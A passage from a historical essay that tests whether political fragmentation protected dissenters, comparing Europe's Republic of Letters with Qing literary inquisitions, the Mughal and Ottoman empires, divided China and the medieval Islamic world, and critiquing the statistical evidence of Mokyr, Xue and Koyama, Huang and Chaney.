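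Ryan and Ahnert tested how much such losses matter by deleting letters, people, years and whole collections from the data at random. Mostly the same people ranked as well connected even with half the letters gone. This is reassuring for many purposes, but it depends on important people leaving traces in someone else's archive. Dissenters are the least likely to do so, because their friends had good reason to burn their letters.

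Ureña-Carrion, Leskinen and colleagues (2021), in *Communication Now and Then*, studied more than 150,000 letters from another catalogue. Some individuals lay on more than half of the shortest paths connecting other people, while nobody lay on as many as 8 per cent in the modern email, telephone and online networks used for comparison. Editors collect the letters of famous people first, which exaggerates the difference. But if even part of the difference is real, the Republic depended on a few well-connected people, and a government could learn a lot by opening their post.

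### Did scholars move less as persecution weakened?

Scholars also met in person, and Mokyr's preliminary 2005 data show how each generation of scientists and other creative people moved around Europe. He expected movement to decline as persecution weakened. But travel was becoming easier, which should have increased it, so he regards even the absence of a rise as consistent with growing tolerance.

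| Born | Average moves | Died outside their own state | Died abroad, counting Britain, Germany and Italy as one country each | Average distance from birthplace to place of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1450–1500 | 4.23 | 45% | 21% | 341 miles |
| 1500–1550 | 4.82 | 50% | 26% | 265 miles |
| 1550–1600 | 3.87 | 46% | 22% | 284 miles |
| 1600–1650 | 3.37 | 24% | 14% | 257 miles |
| 1650–1700 | 3.31 | 32% | 12% | 305 miles |
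| 1700–1750 | 3.62 | 34% | 16% | 384 miles |

The average number of moves fell as Mokyr expected, but the only statistically significant drop from one group to the next came with people born in 1550–1600. They lived through Bruno's execution, and many of them through Galileo's trial and the Thirty Years War, whereas Mokyr dates the turn towards tolerance to after 1650. Deaths abroad fell at about the right time for his argument. But the distances were greatest for the last group, although he writes that all three measures show a decline.

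Religious division could explain the early drop in moves at least as well. Catholic and Protestant universities largely stopped sharing professors after the Reformation, so scholars had fewer places to work. If so, some did not move because borders had become harder to cross, which is nearly the opposite of Mokyr's explanation.

The data cannot show which of these explanations is right, because Mokyr did not separate flight from moves for study or work. Separating them would require a careful study of each scholar's life.

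The regional averages are also hard to interpret. Germans moved far more often than Italians, although both came from divided regions. Italians were more likely than most to die outside the small state where they were born but less likely than most to die outside Italy, so many must have changed rulers without escaping the Roman Inquisition.

A full test of the thesis would also compare Europeans with scholars in a unified empire. Mokyr's sources mainly cover Europeans, and only 24 people in his dataset came from the Middle East or Asia. They moved 1.45 times on average, but this figure may be low only because the editors of the reference works knew less about their lives. He acknowledges that a proper comparison would need much better data on Chinese and other Asian scholars.

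### Who belonged, and who paid

The Republic of Letters was narrow in practice, although an observer in 1699 claimed that it included every nation, every social class and both sexes. Members needed years of education, and relatively few were women or Jews. Mokyr has suggested that it had perhaps a few tens of thousands of members at its peak.

The scholars' small number may have helped to protect them. The cases of Spinoza and Koerbagh suggest that Dutch magistrates worried less about a book in Latin than about one in Dutch. But this protection was of little use to anyone who wanted to persuade ordinary people.

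The Republic's ideals sometimes affected how its members behaved. Grafton reports that Vatican librarians admitted Protestant scholars as freely as Catholic ones. When Jacob Barnet, a Jewish scholar in Oxford, ran away to avoid a public conversion to Christianity, the university imprisoned him. His friend Isaac Casaubon, a Calvinist who had studied Jewish texts with him, acted on his principles and appealed to King James I, to whom he had access. The king had Barnet released and put on a ship to France.

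Most scholars needed a patron, and patrons had their own purposes. Some paid for large histories of the Church to get arguments against the rival confession. In Paris, Huygens depended on the favour of Louis XIV's minister Colbert. Huygens went home ill in 1681 and never returned. Colbert died in 1683, and Louis's treatment of Protestants grew harsher. Scholars could replace a patron more easily because there were many, but they still had to avoid offending the one they had.

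Scholars also enforced orthodoxies on each other. According to Mokyr, Beza warned the logician Petrus Ramus to stay away from Geneva because Ramus had attacked Aristotle. Christian Wolff's own colleagues at Halle persuaded the king of Prussia that Wolff was dangerous. After Wolff's expulsion, the theologians at Jena drew up twenty-seven articles against his philosophy and Leibniz's.

Koyama says the Republic of Letters was open to new ideas while keeping out charlatans. But scholars with the standing to exclude a charlatan could also exclude a dissenter, and because they shared a readership, their judgement could affect his reputation in other states. Hume, who had warned that great reputations could stifle thought, later failed to get a professorship because of his supposed atheism. He had drafted his *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* by the early 1750s, but friends advised him not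 to publish, and the book appeared only in 1779, three years after his death.

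## Suppression in unified empires: Qing China and its comparisons

In 1777, two years before Hume's *Dialogues* appeared in print, a villager in southern China denounced Wang Xihou, a 64-year-old dictionary maker. Wang had praised the Kangxi emperor's official dictionary but remarked that some characters were missing from it, even though it contained 46,000. The provincial governor found nothing treasonous in this, but Kangxi's grandson, the Qianlong emperor, read the book and disagreed. According to Xue and Koyama (2019), in *Autocratic Rule and Social Capital*, Qianlong executed Wang and all his sons and enslaved 21 other relatives. He also punished the publishers and a man who had written a preface, and came close to executing the governor.

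Gibbon's remark about Rome implies that the ruler of a unified empire can silence anyone, which is the second half of the fragmentation thesis. China is the usual example. It had been one empire for much of the time since 221 BCE when the Manchus took Beijing in 1644. Ruling as the Qing dynasty, they prosecuted writers more systematically than earlier dynasties had. Wang had no refuge like Marburg or Rotterdam, but his death alone can't show how far the empire controlled what people thought.

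### How a literary inquisition began

Historians call these prosecutions literary inquisitions. Xue and Koyama count 86 of them between 1661 and 1788. The list they use, compiled from the imperial archives, leaves out open rebellions and court intrigues. Many cases began as private quarrels. Someone reported a suspect text to the county magistrate, who could drop the case or send it up through the prefect and the governor to the emperor for a final decision. Sending a case up was safer than dropping it, because officials who ignored one that the emperor later thought serious faced punishment themselves.

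People could not be sure what counted as an offence. The character for "Qing" is also part of the word for "clear". The authorities prosecuted one man for a poem that asked why the clear wind, which cannot read, turned the pages of his book. Another wrote of the clear wind and the bright moon, and "bright" is the same character as "Ming", the name of the previous dynasty. The emperor reprieved him at the last moment because poets used such phrases all the time.

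In the earlier model, an idea disappeared only if every ruler suppressed it, whereas in China a single informer could start a case. Suppose fifty people see a manuscript and each has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance that none of them does is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 per cent, so someone will probably report the author even though almost every reader is loyal to him. A sympathetic magistrate could decline to pursue the report, but he would take on some of the risk himself.

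A writer's family could be punished even after his death. In 1728 a schoolteacher named Zeng Jing sent General Yue Zhongqi a letter urging him to revolt. The China Project's *Treason in the early Qing* quotes the letter's complaint that barbarians had usurped the throne. The Yongzheng emperor blamed the writings of Lü Liuliang, a scholar who had died in 1683, and punished Lü's family. He pardoned Zeng and published a book for the whole empire to read, containing Zeng's confession and a rebuttal of his arguments. His son Qianlong withdrew the book and executed Zeng soon after taking the throne in 1735. In Prussia, by contrast, a change of ruler in 1740 brought Christian Wolff home from exile.

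### The book searches under Qianlong

In 1773 the Qianlong emperor began collecting books from every province for the *Siku quanshu*, or Complete Library of the Four Treasuries, a huge manuscript library of approved works. Officials were also to look for seditious books. They were slow to do so at first, and in 1774 he complained that they had sent him thousands of books without identifying any as subversive. Historians usually estimate that he eventually banned more than 2,000 works.

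*Into Buddhism, Yet Hardly an Escape* (Lin 2025) describes how officials came to take part. In 1775 Li Huang, a regional military commissioner, noticed a locked and sealed cabinet in a monastery in Guangdong. The monks told him only that every abbot since Kangxi's reign had added a new seal. The cabinet held a book by Dangui, a Ming loyalist monk who had died in 1680. Li's son saw a chance of promotion and urged him to report it.

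Qianlong banned all of Dangui's works. Officials destroyed his books and calligraphy and replaced the monks of his lineage in several monasteries. A former prefect who had helped publish a recent edition was already dead, so they investigated his children, grandchildren and in-laws and confiscated their property. Lin argues that the emperor's temper explains only part of this, because ambitious officials had motives of their own. Li's son later held a series of government posts.

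Even so, the search failed to destroy everything. The monks had hidden the book inside the empire for nearly a century, and Lin can cite a modern facsimile of Dangui's collected writings. Qu Dajun, another Ming loyalist, died in 1696. In 1774 officials punished two of his distant relatives for keeping his books, although one was a half-literate pedlar and the other could not read. *Autocratic Rule and Social Capital* (2018), an earlier draft of Xue and Koyama's study, reports that the Qing eventually banned three of the four novels now considered classics of Chinese literature.

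China also had neighbours who read Chinese. Zhu Shunshui, a Ming loyalist, settled in Japan in 1659 and taught there under a powerful lord's protection. Song Yingxing's illustrated survey of Chinese technology, printed in 1637, became very rare in China under the Qing, and Chinese scholars recovered it in the twentieth century largely through a Japanese edition of 1771. So the fifth condition, the work's return to its readers, could hold even for China, though this book took well over a century to return.

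Closer supervision from Beijing did not necessarily make the emperor better informed about the provinces. Two studies in the Centre for Quantitative History's *Working Papers* (2026) examine reforms that backfired. After 1722 more local officials could report to the emperor in secret, and prefectures with more of these officials became more likely to receive disaster relief even when they had suffered no severe disaster. Later in the century, provincial supervision of county taxes reduced the amount collected, partly because the supervisors kept some of the money. Neither study concerns censorship, but if officials could mislead the emperor about disasters, they could presumably also mislead him about private libraries.

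### What the statistics measure

Xue and Koyama tried to measure the damage by comparing prefectures before and after the first case involving someone from each place. These districts averaged about 15,000 square kilometres in their sample. Their main outcome is the number of local charities, such as orphanages and soup kitchens. The affected prefectures were already richer and more educated, so the comparison uses only prefectures with similar population, terrain and past examination success. The table shows the average number of charities in each group.

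| | 1700 | 1750 | 1800 | 1850 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefectures with an inquisition | 0.47 | 2.42 | 2.95 | 3.42 |
| Prefectures without one | 0.46 | 2.93 | 3.84 | 5.49 |

Charities increased in both groups, but more slowly in prefectures where there had been a case. By 1850 these prefectures had about 38 per cent fewer charities than similar prefectures without a case, which matches the average effect that Xue and Koyama estimate for the decades after a first case. They note in an earlier draft that the data do not record closures, so the gap reflects charities that were never founded.

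Xue and Koyama treat the number of charities as a sign of trust, because a charity often required people from different clans to cooperate. It is a poor measure of how many people held or published forbidden ideas. They also use a biographical dictionary of well-known people, which is a closer measure, although it covers doctors and painters as well as political writers. Among people aged 15 to 30 around the time of a case, the number who became well known was 36 per cent lower. For older people, the effect was smaller and unclear.

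The larger problem is that all these prefectures had the same emperor. If a case frightened scholars throughout China, it affected both groups, and the comparison doesn't measure that fear. The results also can't show what would have happened if China had been divided. The study has been a draft for a long time, and LSE's *Melanie Meng Xue* page still lists a 2021 version among her working papers.

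*The Literary Inquisition* (Koyama and Xue, 2015), a separate working paper, uses data on 88 cases and 1,898 officials who had qualified by examination. Its main estimate is that a province produced about 3.5 fewer such officials per decade after its first case, with other estimates ranging from 1.8 to 4.4 fewer. The count includes only men who passed and took office, so the drop could reflect people who stopped studying or graduates who refused to serve. A man who gave up on office might also have felt freer to write what he liked.

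Koyama and Xue also use the 1982 census to study people aged 80 or over, who were children near the end of the dynasty. Literacy in this group was between 2.25 and 4 percentage points lower in affected prefectures. Koyama and Xue suggest that persecution reduced the number of examination candidates, many of whom worked as village teachers. They also describe the result as a 69 per cent higher probability of being illiterate, which cannot be right if most people of that generation were illiterate. They may have meant the odds. In either case, literacy more than a century after the persecution is evidence of harm to education, but it is weak evidence about whether banned ideas survived.

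### How examinations could produce conformity

Eighty-six cases in 128 years is about one every eighteen months, in an empire that had some 300 million people by 1800. Most educated men never faced an inquisition, but almost all of them prepared for the civil service examinations, the main route to office and high status. From the fourteenth century, candidates had to follow the twelfth-century philosopher Zhu Xi's interpretation of a fixed set of Confucian classics. They began memorising the texts in childhood. Those who failed could usually try again, and many were still sitting the examinations in their thirties.

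The civil service examinations could discourage unorthodox writing without any arrests. If an unorthodox essay halved a candidate's chance at each of the three main levels (prefectural, provincial and metropolitan), his chance of passing all three would fall to an eighth of what it was. A family that had paid for twenty years of schooling would tell him not to risk it, and his teacher, often a failed candidate himself, would train him to write what examiners rewarded. Clerks recopied the scripts to hide the handwriting, so he could not count on a friendly examiner recognising his work.

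In *Autocracy and Stagnation*, a ChinaTalk interview about his book on the examinations, Yasheng Huang blames them for slowing China's technological development. Their effect on dissent is less certain, because candidates had to write orthodox essays but did not have to believe them. Political division would not necessarily have protected dissent. Korea and Vietnam were separate states with their own examinations on the same classics, and Korean scholars defended Zhu Xi at least as strictly as Chinese scholars did. In the model's terms, a shared curriculum raises c even without any agreement between governments.

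### Heterodox thought inside the empire

The last decades of the Ming dynasty, which also ruled a unified China, were remarkably open. Li Zhi, a retired official, published *A Book to Burn* in 1590. He denied that Confucius's judgements should settle right and wrong for every age and defended women's capacity to learn. When local enemies had his home burned down in 1600, he moved to a friend's house near Beijing. Two years later the emperor had him arrested, and Li killed himself in prison. The court ordered the destruction of his books, but printers kept selling them and put his name on works he had not written. Li had found several hosts within the empire, but none could protect him once the emperor intervened.

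Huang Zongxi, who lived through the Manchu conquest, argued in a 1663 book that emperors had come to treat the country as their private property. He refused to serve the Qing and died of old age in 1695. Reformers circulated the book widely in the 1890s.

The Ming and the Qing both ruled a unified China, so unity alone cannot explain why the Qing were harsher. Xue and Koyama offer a model in which a strong ruler with a weak claim to the throne persecutes people to show that he could crush a revolt. The Manchus were foreigners ruling a population that was more than 90 per cent Han Chinese. Literary inquisition cases peaked under Qianlong, during a long internal peace, and his weaker successors held none. This pattern fits the model, although officials hoping for promotion could also have produced part of it.

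Many Qing scholars turned to evidential scholarship, closely studying language and old texts to establish what the classics had originally said. Xue and Koyama regard technical philology as one of the safer choices for frightened writers. It surely was for some, but its results could be radical. Yan Ruoqu, who died in 1704, showed that about half the chapters of the *Book of Documents*, a classic used in the examinations, were later forgeries. Dai Zhen, who worked on Qianlong's library in the 1770s, argued that officials used Zhu Xi's idea of "principle" to condemn the weak, and wrote that people pity a man killed by the law but nobody pities one killed by principle. Dai was attacking the philosophy that examination candidates had to learn, but Qianlong did not punish him. The emperor seems to have cared more about challenges to the Manchus' right to rule, which Dai did not make.

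### Toleration under the Mughals and the Ottomans

Other empires allowed much more religious variety than most European states. The Mughal emperor Akbar, who ruled northern India from 1556 to 1605, abolished the tax on non-Muslims and invited Hindus, Jains, Zoroastrians and Jesuits to debate with Muslim scholars at his court. But the policy depended on the emperor. Akbar's great-grandson Aurangzeb brought the tax back in 1679, four years after executing the leader of the Sikhs.

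The Ottomans let Christians and Jews worship under their own clergy if they paid a special tax and accepted lower legal status. They also took in Jews whom Spain had expelled in 1492. Some of the first antitrinitarian churches formed in Transylvania, an Ottoman vassal state, and the sultan had no interest in enforcing the doctrine of the Trinity for the Habsburgs.

This toleration applied mostly to communities. A Muslim who left Islam faced the death penalty, and in 1527 the authorities in Istanbul executed a scholar, Molla Kabız, for teaching that Jesus ranked above Muhammad. As under the Peace of Augsburg, there was variety across the region but less freedom for any one person to disagree with his own community. People of different faiths could, however, live in the same street, whereas Salzburg expelled its Lutherans.

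### Did the sultans ban printing?

Kathryn Schwartz found no firm evidence for the often repeated story that Sultan Bayezid II banned printing in 1485 and his son Selim I renewed the ban in 1515, on pain of death. Her *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (2017) traces the story through European writers. Jewish exiles from Spain were printing Hebrew books in Istanbul by the early sixteenth century, and Armenians opened a press there in 1567. A Greek press followed in 1627, but Ottoman soldiers raided it the next year after Jesuits, backed by the French ambassador, complained about it. In 1588 Sultan Murad III protected Italian merchants who imported books printed in Arabic script.

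Arab Christians in Aleppo printed a psalter in Arabic script in 1706, so Mokyr is also wrong that nobody in the empire printed a book in that script before 1729. His date is when the press of İbrahim Müteferrika, a convert to Islam from Transylvania, published its first book. The sultan's permit of 1727 let him print dictionaries, histories and works of science but excluded Islamic law and commentaries on the Qur'an.

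The exclusion did restrict printing, and a printer who needed the sultan's permission had little independence. But it doesn't explain why Muslims waited so long to ask for permission to print. Scribes already supplied books to a small reading public, Arabic type was expensive to make, and many of Müteferrika's copies were unsold when he died. Religious scholars may also have feared losing control over texts. Historians disagree about how much each cause mattered, so the late start of Muslim printing is weak evidence that a unified empire suppressed the press.

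### Other explanations for Europe's divergence from China

In his latest book, *Two Paths to Prosperity* (2025), Mokyr and his co-authors Avner Greif and Guido Tabellini put less weight on borders than on the difference between Chinese clans and European corporations, which were self-governing bodies such as guilds and universities. They date the split to about the year 1000, after the Church had weakened Europe's large kinship groups by restricting marriage between relatives. Chinese clans provided their members with schooling, welfare and help in disputes, and they helped emperors govern with few officials. They made fewer demands for independent rights than European corporations, which bargained with rulers over taxes and legal rights and so helped to produce parliaments.

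A university could defend a dissenting professor in its own name. A clan was more exposed because Qing law punished a writer's relatives for his offence, which gave them a reason to search his shelves before the magistrate did. Qu Dajun's son escaped execution by reporting himself for owning his father's books.

The strength of clans is also hard to separate from the effects of repression. The Qing closed private academies and, from 1652, banned meetings to discuss ideas. The charities that Xue and Koyama find missing were often joint efforts between clans. Repression may therefore have kept China's scholars from building something closer to corporations, although clans had become important centuries before Qing rule.

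Unity also had benefits. In *Unified China and Divided Europe* (2018), Chiu Yu Ko, Mark Koyama and Tuan-Hwee Sng argue that China faced one dominant threat, from the northern steppe, which favoured a single large state, while Europe faced smaller threats from several directions. In their account, an empire without equal rivals could keep taxes low, and its population grew faster in peacetime, but an invasion or a collapse at the centre could harm the whole country at once.

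Jean-Laurent Rosenthal and R. Bin Wong reach a different conclusion about growth in *Before and Beyond Divergence* (2011). They argue that Europe's wars drove manufacturers behind city walls, where labour was expensive and capital relatively cheap, so they had more reason to use machines. Chinese manufacturers could work safely in the countryside, where labour was cheaper. In this explanation, political division helped cause Europe's industrial lead, but as an unintended effect of very destructive wars, and sheltering heretics played no part.

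Low taxes also limited how much a Chinese emperor could censor, because they paid for few officials. Around 1800 the empire had roughly 1,300 county magistrates, each responsible for more than 200,000 people on average. A magistrate had to collect taxes, judge lawsuits and keep order with a small staff, and he usually moved to another county within a few years. He could act when an informer brought him a suspect book, but he had little time to search for such books himself.

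## Divided China and the divided Islamic world as tests

China was often divided before the Qing emperors ruled it. Rival states shared it for more than five centuries before 221 BCE, for most of the time between 220 and 589 CE, and again until the Mongols conquered the last of them in 1279. The Islamic world also split into many states from the ninth century onwards. If political division protects dissent, it should have done so in these places too, although most of them had neither a Reformation nor a printing press.

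### The Hundred Schools and the First Emperor

Chen and Ma (2023), in *States and Wars*, count thirty states in China in 770 BCE, a number that conquest gradually reduced over the period to 221 BCE. Later writers called the rival thinkers of these centuries the Hundred Schools. Many of them lived by advising rulers, and they could leave when a ruler stopped listening. Confucius spent about fourteen years travelling between states, looking for a ruler who would follow his advice. In the fourth century BCE the kings of Qi began paying scholars of different schools to live in their capital and argue with one another. The philosopher Xunzi taught there until, according to the traditional account, slander drove him out. He moved to Chu, where the chief minister gave him a county to govern.

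Li Si, one of Xunzi's pupils, made the competition argument two thousand years before Kant. He came from Chu and worked for the king of Qin, who in 237 BCE ordered all foreign advisers to leave. Li Si wrote that this would hand Qin's talent to its enemies, and the king cancelled the order. By 221 BCE the king had conquered the other states and become the First Emperor, so offended scholars no longer had rival courts to go to. Eight years later Li Si, by then his chancellor, proposed burning most privately owned books of history and philosophy.

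Historians dispute how much the government destroyed. The main source is Sima Qian, who wrote about a century later under the Han dynasty, which had replaced Qin and had an interest in discrediting it. In his account, the order spared books on medicine, divination and farming, as well as copies that belonged to court scholars. He also reports that in 212 BCE the emperor had more than 460 people killed in the capital. The affair began when two magicians who had promised an elixir of immortality fled, though later tradition made the victims Confucian martyrs. Much of the philosophy survived, but less of the conquered states' histories did, probably because most copies were in royal archives that Qin had captured.

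Qin, one of the least tolerant states, won this long competition. Chen and Ma attribute its victory to direct rule by appointed officials, promotion for success in war, the registration of households for tax and conscription, and collective punishment. Shang Yang, the minister who introduced much of this, fled when a new ruler ordered his arrest in 338 BCE. An innkeeper reportedly turned him away because Shang Yang's own law forbade lodging travellers without papers. He crossed into the state of Wei, but Wei sent him back, partly because he had once betrayed it and partly because it feared Qin.

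The thinkers who benefited from division mostly wanted it to end. When a king asked Mencius, the best-known Confucian after Confucius, how the world could be settled, he answered that unity would settle it. Chen and Ma point out that the Confucians and their main opponents, the Legalists, both wanted a single ruler for everyone, though they disagreed about how he should govern.

### Monks who crossed the border

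The clearest Chinese case of a border protecting a banned belief comes from the centuries between the Han and Sui dynasties. Buddhism had spread widely, and several rulers tried to suppress it. In 574 the emperor of Northern Zhou abolished both Buddhism and Daoism, and in 577 he extended the ban to a neighbouring state he had just conquered. A monk named Jingsong led some 300 others to the southern state of Chen, whose ruler welcomed them. Another monk, Tanqian, whose case meets all five conditions, also fled south. There he studied a philosophical treatise that northern monks hardly knew, and he returned to teach it after northern rulers restored Buddhism around 580.

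In 845, when China was unified under the Tang dynasty, the emperor attacked Buddhism again. Officials reported destroying 4,600 monasteries and forcing about 260,000 monks and nuns back into ordinary life. Buddhists had no rival Chinese state to flee to, but Ennin, a Japanese monk travelling in China, wrote that some nearly independent governors north of the Yellow River refused to carry out the order. The emperor died the next year, his successor reversed the policy, and Buddhism recovered. Christianity and Manichaeism, which the same emperor had also banned, had far fewer followers and never regained their position. A short persecution could permanently damage a small religion if its followers had nowhere to wait it out.

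Borders did little to protect other dissenters in the centuries when China was divided. Around 507 the scholar Fan Zhen argued that the soul dies with the body, and the devoutly Buddhist emperor of Liang had more than sixty people write refutations. Fan survived because the emperor chose to argue with him. In the 260s the government of Wei executed the poet Ji Kang, who had mocked Confucian propriety, even though Wei still had a rival state to the south.

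### Huang's count of inventions

Yasheng Huang, the MIT professor who blames the examinations for China's technological decline, calls the centuries between Han and Sui China's "European moment". *The Rise and Fall of the EAST* (2023), from Jesus College, Cambridge, describes his evidence. He and his collaborators listed 10,350 Chinese inventions from the fifth century BCE to the nineteenth century CE, using Joseph Needham's multi-volume history of Chinese science and a history by the Chinese Academy of Sciences. They counted every invention equally. Huang says in his ChinaTalk interview that they divided each period's total by its population. Inventions per head were highest between 220 and 580, and he says this remains true when major inventions count for more.

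Dividing by population is risky for these centuries because the records missed many people. The Han census of 2 CE listed almost 60 million people, and the register of 280 listed about 16 million. War and disease killed many of the missing, but many others were hiding from tax collectors or living as dependants of powerful families. Historians have to estimate how many people went uncounted, and an estimate that is half the true population doubles the calculated number of inventions per head.

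The dates also fit the fragmentation thesis poorly. SCCEI's *Lessons of History* (2023) summarises a lecture in which Huang put the peak era between the fourth century BCE and the sixth century CE. China was unified under Qin and Han for more than 400 of those 1,000 years.

Huang's explanation relies on ideological uniformity as well as political unity. According to the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science's *Reframing the Needham Question* (2025), his book in progress dates the decline in China's inventiveness to the late sixth century and gives the examinations an important role in it. But in the early Tang the most prestigious examination usually passed only a few dozen men a year, so it is hard to see how it could have affected inventiveness so soon. Inventions are also rarely dissenting ideas, so a government that executed philosophers might still have welcomed a better plough.

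### The Song and its northern rivals

Huang admits that the Song dynasty (960–1279) challenges his argument, because it was so inventive and, in his view, a unified empire. But the Song never ruled all of China. They shared it with the Liao and Western Xia states and later with the Jin, and in 1005 they made a treaty that treated Liao as an equal. If the Song count as one state among several, their inventiveness supports the fragmentation thesis.

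The evidence on dissent is less favourable. In 1079 the Song government tried the poet Su Shi for verses that criticised its policies, and later banished him as far as the island of Hainan. In 1103, two years after his death, the court ordered the printing blocks for his works destroyed. His brother had visited Liao as an envoy in 1089 and found people there reading Su Shi, even though the Song restricted the export of books. A Song ban could not stop people in rival states from reading his poems, but Su Shi never tried to leave. Nor did Zhu Xi, whose philosophy the government banned as "false learning" in the 1190s. He died in 1200 with the ban in force. It ended two years later because court politics had changed, and his teaching eventually became the orthodoxy of the examinations.

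Chen and Ma searched China's official histories for the character meaning "unity" and found that it became much more common in the years 900–1300, when China had rival emperors. They take this as a sign of how strong the ideal remained despite division. But a later dynasty usually compiled the history of the one before it. The Mongols' historians wrote the histories of the Song, Liao and Jin after reunification, so some of the references to unity may be the historians' own.

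### Ibn Sina and al-Biruni between courts

The Abbasid caliphs in Baghdad lost control of most of their empire during the ninth and tenth centuries. By 1000, a scholar in Iran or Central Asia could look for work at several rival courts that all used Arabic for scholarship.

The philosopher and physician Ibn Sina, known in Europe as Avicenna, worked for at least five rulers. As a teenager he treated the ruler of Bukhara, who let him use the palace library. The ruler's dynasty fell in 999, and Ibn Sina moved to Gurganj, south of the Aral Sea. Around 1012 he set out to join Qabus, a ruler near the Caspian known for supporting scholars, but rebels overthrew Qabus before Ibn Sina arrived. In Hamadan, in western Iran, he treated the ruler, who made him vizier in gratitude. The troops mutinied and demanded his death, but the ruler only dismissed him and soon reinstated him. The next ruler's government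 imprisoned him for four months for writing secretly to the ruler of Isfahan. He then escaped to Isfahan disguised as a Sufi, or Muslim mystic, and was based there until he died in 1037.

Most theologians rejected Ibn Sina's teaching that the world had no beginning in time, but none of these moves followed a condemnation of his philosophy. Division gave him employers and let him escape from politics. In a famous story, he fled Gurganj because Mahmud of Ghazna, a conqueror and strict Sunni, demanded that its scholars be sent to him. The story dates from more than a century later and may not be true.

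Mahmud certainly took al-Biruni, an astronomer who had earlier worked for Qabus, to Ghazna, in modern Afghanistan, after conquering his homeland in 1017. Under Mahmud's protection, al-Biruni used the ruler's campaigns to study India, and around 1030 he finished a remarkably fair account of Hindu beliefs. Mahmud was much harsher in Rayy, a city in northern Iran where Ibn Sina had once worked. When he captured it in 1029, his men burned books of philosophy, according to the chronicler Ibn al-Athir, destroying libraries that had supported other scholars.

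### The taifa kingdoms of Spain

Muslim Spain can be compared before and after it divided. In the tenth century the caliph al-Hakam II built a royal library in Córdoba. Harman, in *Islam's Problematic Relationship With Science*, writes that it reportedly held 400,000 books in 976, and that even a tenth of that would have far exceeded the 690 in the greatest Christian library of the time. Al-Hakam died that year and left a young son. The minister who took power, al-Mansur, wanted the support of religious scholars, so he let them remove and burn works on logic, astrology and other ancient sciences.

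The caliphate collapsed between 1009 and 1031 into about thirty small states called taifas. Said al-Andalusi, a judge in Toledo, wrote in 1068 that the rest of the library had been sold and scattered, that books hidden from al-Mansur had reappeared, and that people could study the ancient sciences more freely. The king of Zaragoza, al-Mu'taman, wrote an important treatise on geometry.

The jurist Ibn Hazm found the taifas less helpful. He attacked the school of law that dominated Spain, and the governor of Majorca sheltered him for several years until local jurists turned against Ibn Hazm. The king of Seville had his books burned. Ibn Hazm replied in verse that burning the paper could not destroy what he carried in his heart. He spent his last years on a family estate in the west, and several of his major works survive.

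The taifa kings were too weak to defend themselves, so after Castile took Toledo in 1085, they asked the Almoravids, a strict Muslim dynasty from North Africa, for help. The Almoravids defeated Castile the next year. From 1090, with the approval of leading jurists, they overthrew the kings who had invited them. In 1109 they burned the writings of al-Ghazali, a theologian who had endorsed their rule.

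### Chaney's data on scientists

Chaney (2023), in *Religion and the Rise and Fall of Islamic Science*, measured the longer trend. He combined modern library records with old biographical dictionaries and found 31,888 authors who died in the Islamic world between 800 and 1500. He estimates that this is about 40 per cent of all who worked there. The table gives the share of authors in each of three groups. Madrasas were colleges mainly for Islamic law, and the last column covers authors whose beliefs conservative religious scholars considered deviant.

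| Died in | Scientists | Worked or studied in a madrasa | "Deviant" Muslims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800–999 | 3.9% | 0.1% | 3.8% |
| 1000–1099 | 3.1% | 0.3% | 4.1% |
| 1100–1199 | 2.8% | 1.6% | 2.7% |
| 1200–1299 | 3.0% | 2.9% | 0.3% |
| 1300–1399 | 2.3% | 7.8% | 0.2% |
| 1400–1499 | 1.7% | 7.2% | 0.1% |

The figures for scientists come from Chaney's regressions, which match his total of 963 scientists. His summary table gives slightly different ones.

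Chaney blames the decline of science on the political rise of conservative religious scholars. Secular government officials had supported science, partly because they needed mathematics and partly because rational argument weakened their religious rivals. From the eleventh century their bureaucracies shrank, while rulers endowed madrasas and gave religious scholars salaries. The share of scientists fell first in the east, where madrasas appeared first, and the fall began more than a century before the Mongols arrived. In the west the share did not clearly fall until the fifteenth century.

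Scientists' share of authors can fall without science declining. Chaney's figures imply that about 200 scientists died in the eleventh century, up from an average of 160 per century over the previous two. Their share fell because the number of other authors grew faster. Historians such as George Saliba and Sonja Brentjes deny that science declined then, and Qidwai (2024) writes in *History of science, religion and the 'big picture'* that historians have discredited older stories about science and Islam that the public still believes. Many later scientists held religious posts. Ibn al-Shatir, whose planetary models closely resemble some that Copernicus used, was timekeeper at the great mosque of Damascus in the fourteenth century. Chaney finds that more than half of the scientists after 1200 were also religious authorities, up from 7 per cent before 1000, but he reads this as a sign that science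 had to serve approved purposes.

His data provide little evidence about the taifas. The share of scientists in the Spanish records did not change significantly in the eleventh century, but that share is only about 11 people among nearly 1,600 authors.

The last column comes closest to measuring dissent, and it fits the fragmentation thesis least well. Authors with "deviant" beliefs held their share through the eleventh century and had almost disappeared from the records by the thirteenth. The compilers may have left some of them out. But the Islamic world still had many rulers in 1300, so if the drop is even partly real, having many rulers was not enough to protect dissent.

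Schäfer and Spruk (2024), in *Islamic Law, Western European Law and the Roots of Middle East's Long Divergence*, suggest why. As the caliphs lost power, independent jurists took over the interpretation of the law and built a body of religious law that applied in every Muslim state, so the law became more uniform as politics fragmented. An author who crossed a border would find a new ruler but judges trained on many of the same texts, much as an Italian who left Tuscany for the Papal States remained subject to the Inquisition. Schäfer and Spruk date the decisive change to the thirteenth century, later than Chaney does. They also find that cities with more madrasas grew faster before then, so madrasas were not harmful in every respect.

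Rivalry between rulers may have helped the jurists. The Seljuk Turks, who took Baghdad in 1055, were Sunnis competing with a Shia dynasty in Cairo. Their vizier Nizam al-Mulk founded a madrasa in Baghdad in the 1060s, and later Sunni dynasties founded many more. A ruler who had won his throne by force needed respected scholars to vouch for him. Here competition for prestige favoured orthodoxy, as it later did when Louis XIV revoked the Edict of Nantes. Chaney (2019), in *Religion, Political Power and Human Capital Formation*, concludes that a capable secular state can help science by restraining religious interests, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that weak government protects thinkers.

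### The Hume–Kant claim across Asia

*Political Competition, Innovation and Growth in the History of Asian Civilizations*, a 2004 book edited by Peter Bernholz and Roland Vaubel, tested the claim on several of these regions together. The editors reasoned that because China, India, Japan and the Middle East had all had long periods of division, any benefit of rivalry between states should appear there too.

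According to *Why did European economies suddely outperform Asian economies* (Guptara, 2005), the chapter on China stressed the drawbacks of central control, while the chapter on Japan described the difficulties of total decentralisation. The chapters on India and the Middle East attributed slow growth to the uniformity of those societies. That explanation would fit a region with many rulers and one body of religious law.

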